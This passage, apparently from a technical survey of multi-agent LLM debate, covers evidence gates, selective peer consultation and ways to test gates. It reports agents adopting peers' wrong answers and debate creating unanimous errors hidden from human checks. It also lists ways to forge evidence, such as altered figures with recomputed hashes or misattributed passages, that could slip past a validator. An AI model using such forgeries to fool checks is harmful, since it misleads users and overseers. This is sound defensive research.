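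Another option is to apply the gate only where a wrong change would do serious harm. If a harmful change is *w* times as bad as a missed correction, the gate is worth using when *w* × *h* exceeds *b* by more than the burden of checking, measured in missed corrections. The warning by Hao and colleagues blocked about 1.5 beneficial adoptions for each harmful one, so even ignoring the burden of checking, it would be worth using only if *w* were above 1.5. For ordinary quiz questions, *w* is 1, because a wrong answer is equally wrong whether the agent kept it or adopted it. For an agent that deletes files, *w* can be higher, because wrongly agreeing to a deletion may be irreversible, while wrongly refusing leaves the files in place for another attempt.

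#### Consulting a peer only when uncertain

Yoa and colleagues' method, Leader-Adaptive Structured Engagement (LASE), saves computation before any disagreement arises by consulting other agents only when the first agent seems uncertain. That agent, the leader, answers alone, and the system checks the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If they indicate confidence, the procedure ends. Otherwise, one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a second peer offers support, and if the leader remains uncertain after that, the system may call on an expert.

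The expected cost is

cost of the leader's answer + probability of uncertainty × cost of consulting a peer.

If an answer takes 1,000 tokens and a consultation takes another 2,000, a leader that consults only when uncertain, on one question in five, uses an average of 1,400 tokens per question. Consulting on every question would use 3,000. The table shows the measured accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. The vote used seven answers, and the debate had three agents and two rounds.

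| Model and test | One answer | Vote | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

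LASE used about a tenth as many tokens as debate, a saving large enough to trust. The accuracy gains are less certain. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, LASE beat the vote by four answers with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also did better on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, which suggests that something besides difficulty affected the scores, perhaps the way a program read the answers. The gain over a single answer can't be credited to the peers, because there was no run in which an uncertain leader reconsidered alone.

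This method does not catch errors the leader makes confidently. When the least probable token in the leader's answer had a probability of at least 99%, the answer was right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven of these answers was wrong and no peer saw it. When that probability was below 50%, accuracy was 50.9%. This probability is informative enough to save money on routine questions, but it is a poor reason to skip a check before an irreversible action.

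Using fewer tokens doesn't always shorten the wait. Seven agents can answer at the same time and then vote, but the full LASE sequence has five calls that must run in order: leader, challenger, leader, supporter, leader. If each call takes ten seconds, the vote takes about ten seconds and the LASE sequence about 50, before any expert joins in. Easy questions would be answered quickly with few tokens, so the longest waits would fall on users with hard questions.

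A system could use both LASE, which controls when peers may speak, and an evidence gate, which controls what their messages may change. Yoa and colleagues prove that selective consultation improves accuracy under certain assumptions, including that consulting peers doesn't make the leader do worse on average when none of them is right. Harmful adoption breaks that assumption. A gate on the leader's revisions could help restore it, but would also block some of the corrections that the proof depends on.

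A gate run by software also gives a simple rule for when to end a debate. If the router always calculates the official answers from the starting odds and the set of valid items, a round that adds no new valid item can't change those answers. The debate can end after such a round unless an agent is still searching, but the router should first retry any item it rejected because of a timeout, since that item might contain the missing correction.

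## Testing a gate before relying on it

A gate can do well in a test for reasons unrelated to evidence. The agents may have been about to change their answers anyway, or every peer in the test may have been wrong, so an agent that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The steps below rule out such explanations one at a time.

| Step | What to run | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents answer again without peer messages | How many changes happen without peers |
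| 2 | Agents face correct and wrong peers equally often | Whether the gate blocks bad changes more than good ones |
| 3 | The same questions with no discussion, with an equally expensive vote, and with the evidence but no gate | Whether the gate itself adds anything |
| 4 | Messages with the same evidence but different wording, confidence and sender | Whether anything besides evidence changes the answer |
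| 5 | Messages with the same wording but damaged evidence | Whether the validator notices |
| 6 | A count of wrong answers that all agents share | Whether the agents now fail together |
| 7 | A larger test, its size calculated from the earlier counts | Whether the gain could be due to chance |

### Changes that happen without peers

Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o agents reconsider disputed questions. Without any peer message, the agents changed 37.0% of their 5,200 answers. They changed 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The last figure alone would therefore overstate how many answers changed because of peers.

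Agents changed their answers 9.9 percentage points more often when they saw their peers' answers than in the control, but this is a net figure. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in the control, so 1,094 changed only with peers' answers. Another 581 changed only in the control. The difference between these two groups is 513 answers, which divided by 5,200 gives the 9.9 points.

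The subtraction fails for Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74.1% of its answers when working alone and 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers. Subtracting the first figure from the second would give peers an influence of minus 26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied an otherwise unstable model.

It is better to start both runs from the same first answer and count only the agents that kept it in the control. Of the 3,277 GPT-4o answers that stayed the same in the control, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the agent could see one. Some of these agents may still have changed by chance. An agent with a 30% chance of changing its answer in any run has a 70% chance of keeping it through one control run but only a 17% chance of keeping it through five (0.7⁵), so five control runs would exclude most such agents.

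An experimenter can also choose one answer for the peer to give and measure how often the agent gives that answer with and without the peer's message. In one experiment described earlier, GPT-4o chose the peer's wrong answer in 63.6% of cases after seeing it and in 8.2% without a peer. Both figures count the same outcome, so the experimenter can subtract them and attribute the difference, about 55 percentage points, to the message.

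The control should use the same instruction as the debate. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its previous answers to the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions without its reasoning. It changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to reconsider. If a debate prompt says "reconsider" and the control says "answer again", the experimenter would attribute to the peers about 8 percentage points of change that the wording caused. A report should also state which questions its rates include. These rates cover all 198 questions, but in the main experiment's control, 39.2% of answers changed on the disputed questions alone.

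In the control, GPT-4o reconsidered the disputed MMLU-Pro questions without any peers, correcting 727 answers and changing 452 from right to wrong. A gate that refuses every change without outside evidence would block all of these changes, a net loss of 275 correct answers. A designer can avoid this loss by letting agents reconsider alone first and using the reconsidered answer as the fallback.

### Correct and wrong peers in equal measure

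An ordinary debate rarely tests responses to correct and wrong peers equally, because a wrong agent often has no correct peer to follow. The experimenter can write the peers' answers instead, as Hao and colleagues did for 250 GPT-4o agents that had first answered wrongly. They varied the peers' answers while keeping each agent's first answer the same, and rotated the order of the peers. Only 5.6% of the agents ended up right when none of the four peer answers was correct, compared with 61.2% when two were.

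A test of a gate needs the reverse case as well. It should include equal numbers of

- right agents whose peers give a wrong answer
- wrong agents whose peers give the right answer
- wrong agents whose peers give a different wrong answer.

Each group should have the same number of disagreeing peers and include some messages with no evidence, some with sound evidence and some with misleading evidence.

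The experimenter should then report harmful, beneficial and wrong-to-wrong changes separately. The 960 GPT-4o changes above included 295 harmful, 349 beneficial and 316 wrong-to-wrong changes. A gate that cut the total to 480 might have removed mostly harmful changes or mostly beneficial ones, and the total wouldn't show which. Wrong-to-wrong changes don't affect an agent's accuracy, but they can affect the team's vote, and they show that something other than the truth persuaded the agent.

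Accuracy on the accepted answers that change the model's first answer is a better measure of a gate's effect than accuracy on all accepted answers. On SciFact, 60.8% of the 51 answers that Alqithami's gate accepted were right, but only 55.6% of the 36 that differed from the model's first answer were.

With equal numbers of harmful and beneficial changes, the experimenter can measure both kinds of error with similar precision, but real debates will contain a different mix. Suppose the gate lets through 10% of harmful changes and 60% of beneficial ones, and an ungated debate would produce 90 harmful and 30 beneficial changes. The gate would then let through 9 harmful and 18 beneficial changes. The designer can put these numbers into the break-even condition.

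### What the gate has to beat

The comparison without discussion should include agents that reconsider alone, because a single immediate answer is too weak a baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that several rounds of revision generally improved on a single answer, although debate left Ministral-3-8B below its single-answer score of 24.7% on GSM-Hard. They also found that agents gained as much by correcting themselves as by reading peers' answers.

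A system should be compared with a majority vote that uses as much compute. The five-agent debate with reasoning that Hao and colleagues ran used about ten times as many tokens as one answer, so it should be compared with a vote of ten agents. They tested a vote of five but not a vote of ten. For a gated debate, the compute used for searching and validating counts too, and might be enough for several more votes.

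Technical failures can also favour one side in a comparison. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat a vote on the agents' first answers by about three points on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, but by only about one point when they excluded questions with unreadable answers. Unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common in the first round, so they made the vote look worse than it was. They had already raised the limit on response length from 512 to 2,048 tokens, because the lower limit cut off between 28% and 50% of Qwen's responses before the final answer.

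Running the agents with the same evidence but no gate shows how much of the benefit comes from the evidence and how much from the gate. In Alqithami's simulation, agents were no more accurate with a gate that required one or three items of evidence than with the evidence alone.

It also helps to test a gate that refuses changes at random, at the same overall rate as the real one. On SciFact, Alqithami's gate blocked 58 of 70 harmful changes and 19 of 39 beneficial ones, or 71% of the two groups combined. This gained 39 correct answers over the ungated model that had read the same passages and messages. Blocking 71% at random would stop about 49 harmful and 28 beneficial changes, a gain of about 22. More than half of the improvement would therefore have come from refusing most changes, regardless of their evidence. The other 17 answers better measure how well the gate detected support.

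### The same evidence in a different message

The next step is to vary a message's wording, confidence and sender while keeping its evidence the same. If a peer attaches the same database page on Ganymede each time, the official answer should be the same whether the message is worded tentatively or confidently, and whether it comes from a professor or an unknown agent.

Alqithami's 2,000 matched pairs of messages tested only the router. Its rules checked only whether a valid item supported either answer, and the program never used the fields that differed within each pair, so it would have passed with any number of pairs. Such a test can find a programming error, but it can't show whether a confident message affects the agents' search for evidence.

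To test a gate, the experimenter has to run the whole system, from the peer's message to the answer the user receives. An experiment by Batra and colleagues is a good template. They compared six descriptions of a peer, all with the same number of tokens. They also used both strong and weak arguments, and switched which option the peer recommended so that a preference for one option couldn't distort the result.

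Two runs with identical messages may end differently by chance. Suppose the official answer differs in 8% of pairs of runs with different senders and in 7% of pairs with the same sender. Only the extra percentage point could be due to the sender. The experimenter should therefore include identical pairs. The experimenter should also run the test without the gate to confirm that the sender affects the agents.

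In Alqithami's SciFact data, Qwen2.5-7B received opposing messages that were terse, fluent, written to sound prestigious, or presented as the view of a majority. Without passages or a gate, these produced 87, 90, 89 and 89 harmful changes respectively on the 200 claims. Because the averages hardly differed even without a gate, a gate that produced equal results for terse and prestigious messages would have proved little with this model. Style may still have affected the results on individual claims, and some messages mentioned unidentified studies, so the apparent evidence wasn't held fully constant.

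### The same message with damaged evidence

One way to test a gate is to keep a claim's wording the same and change the evidence. In Alqithami's test of this kind, which used 108 SciFact items, the full gate rejected every altered item and accepted the intact ones.

This result also follows largely from the construction. The altered content no longer matched its stored hash, and the test measured age against a fixed time in the program rather than a real clock. Alqithami made the candidate answers to match the items' labels, so the figures are not rates for naturally occurring attacks. Most importantly, the gate accepted the 108 intact items even though the validator's label was wrong for 54 of them, so a gate can score perfectly on this check when half of the evidence it accepts is false.

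A harder test damages the evidence in ways that leave the formal record in order. For the moon question, the experimenter could

- change Ganymede's diameter from 5,270 to 4,880 km and calculate a new hash
- cut "Until 1980, astronomers believed" from the start of a sentence about Titan
- attribute a passage about Saturn's moons to a page about the whole solar system
- give a page from the 1970s today's retrieval date.

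The test also needs harmless alterations, such as different line breaks or a longer quotation from the same page. A gate that rejects these along with the damaged items is rejecting anything unfamiliar. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the validator's rules prepares the items, since the validator's designer will tend to think of attacks it already catches.

If the gate rejects all of 108 independently chosen attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. That calculation applies only to attacks like those in the sample. It can't be used for Alqithami's alterations, because the rules guaranteed that the gate would succeed against them.

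### Wrong answers that everyone shares

A team of agents can keep the same accuracy while its errors become harder to notice. Batra and colleagues counted the questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer after three rounds of debate, and compared that with the count for agents that had reflected separately for three rounds.

| Model | Unanimous and wrong, separate reflection | Unanimous and wrong, debate | Increase in points |
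|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 9.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8% | 19.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | not given | not given | 3.6 |

The Qwen increase is due to rounding. On the same questions, the majority vote after debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than the first vote, so a test that reported only accuracy would have shown a small improvement.

With Llama, debate would add about 74 unanimous errors per 1,000 questions. A person asked to check only the questions on which agents disagree would see none of these errors. The problem was worst when the first majority was wrong. In those cases, debate ended with all agents agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after separate reflection.

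Debate can also produce more unanimous right answers, so the experimenter should report the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. Suppose unanimous right answers rise from 600 to 800 per 1,000 questions and unanimous wrong answers rise from 66 to 98. The wrong share rises only from 9.9% to 10.9%, but a person who checks only disagreements misses 32 more errors.

Batra and colleagues did not test a gate. A gate that blocks unsupported changes might bring the number of shared errors back towards the level seen when agents reflect separately. But a single false item that passes the validator can reach every agent at once, so a test should count shared errors in rounds with accepted evidence as well as rounds without it.

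### Questions without an answer key

None of these counts is possible for questions such as whether a city should build a new tram line, because there is no correct answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score the discussion instead. Their measures include

- engagement, the average change in an agent's stance, weighted by the quality of its reasoning
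- responsiveness, how often an agent moves towards the rest of the group, with the same weighting
- influence asymmetry, which is 0 if all agents influence each other equally and 1 if a single agent has all the influence
- balance, which is low if the group suddenly agrees or swings back and forth.

Stances run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and a language model rates the reasoning from 0 to 1. An agent that moves from −1 to +1 with reasoning rated 0.5 adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the engagement total before averaging. Pitre and colleagues report that their measures matched human preferences better than consensus did, and that on questions with an answer key, better scores were associated with more correct answers.

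For an evidence gate, however, some of these scores are misleading. A gate that rightly blocks unsupported changes will reduce engagement and responsiveness. If only one agent has found a relevant document, the team may need high influence asymmetry. A fluent rationalization may also get a high rating for reasoning. The measures are more useful for finding transcripts worth reading, such as a debate in which everyone suddenly adopted one agent's view, than for deciding whether a gate works.

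### How many questions a test needs

Alqithami's gate made 20 beneficial and 12 harmful changes on 200 claims. If the gate had no effect on accuracy, each of these 32 changes would be equally likely to help or harm, and a split at least this uneven would occur 21.5% of the time (*p* = 0.215). For *p* to fall below the usual limit of 0.05, at least 23 of the 32 changes would have had to be beneficial.

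The test was too small for its result to show that the gate has no effect. If the true share of beneficial changes were 62.5% (20/32), a test with 32 changes would reach *p* < 0.05 only about 18% of the time. This probability is the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%.

If *r* is the true share of beneficial changes, the number of changes needed is approximately

[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*r*(1 − *r*))]² ÷ (*r* − 0.5)².

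The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and the 0.84 to 80% power. With *r* = 0.625, the result is about 123 changes. Only 16% of the claims (32 of 200) produced a beneficial or harmful change, so the test would need 123 ÷ 0.16, or about 770 claims.

Even that may be too few, because the observed split of 20 to 12 could overstate the benefit. If the true share of changes that help is 55%, the test needs about 780 changes and 4,900 claims. The number needed depends just as much on what the gate is compared with. Alqithami's gate was also compared with the same model reading the passages and messages without a gate. The gate was right on 58 claims that the ungated model got wrong, and wrong on 19 that it got right. Detecting a difference that large would take only about 73 claims. A designer could therefore quickly prove that a gate improves on a bad debate and still not know whether it improves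 on having no debate.

The calculation treats questions as independent. Five agents' answers to the same question aren't five independent results, so Batra and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions with all their answers. Results from similar questions aren't fully independent either. Their benchmark includes 610 questions built from only 156 basic scenarios and claims, so versions of the same scenario should stay together in the analysis.

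The designer should also set the validator's thresholds before the test, using separate questions. Alqithami used 809 other claims for this and fixed the settings before scoring the 200. The designer should fix the number of questions in advance too. If an experimenter keeps adding questions and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, a gate that does nothing will appear to have an effect far more than 5% of the time.
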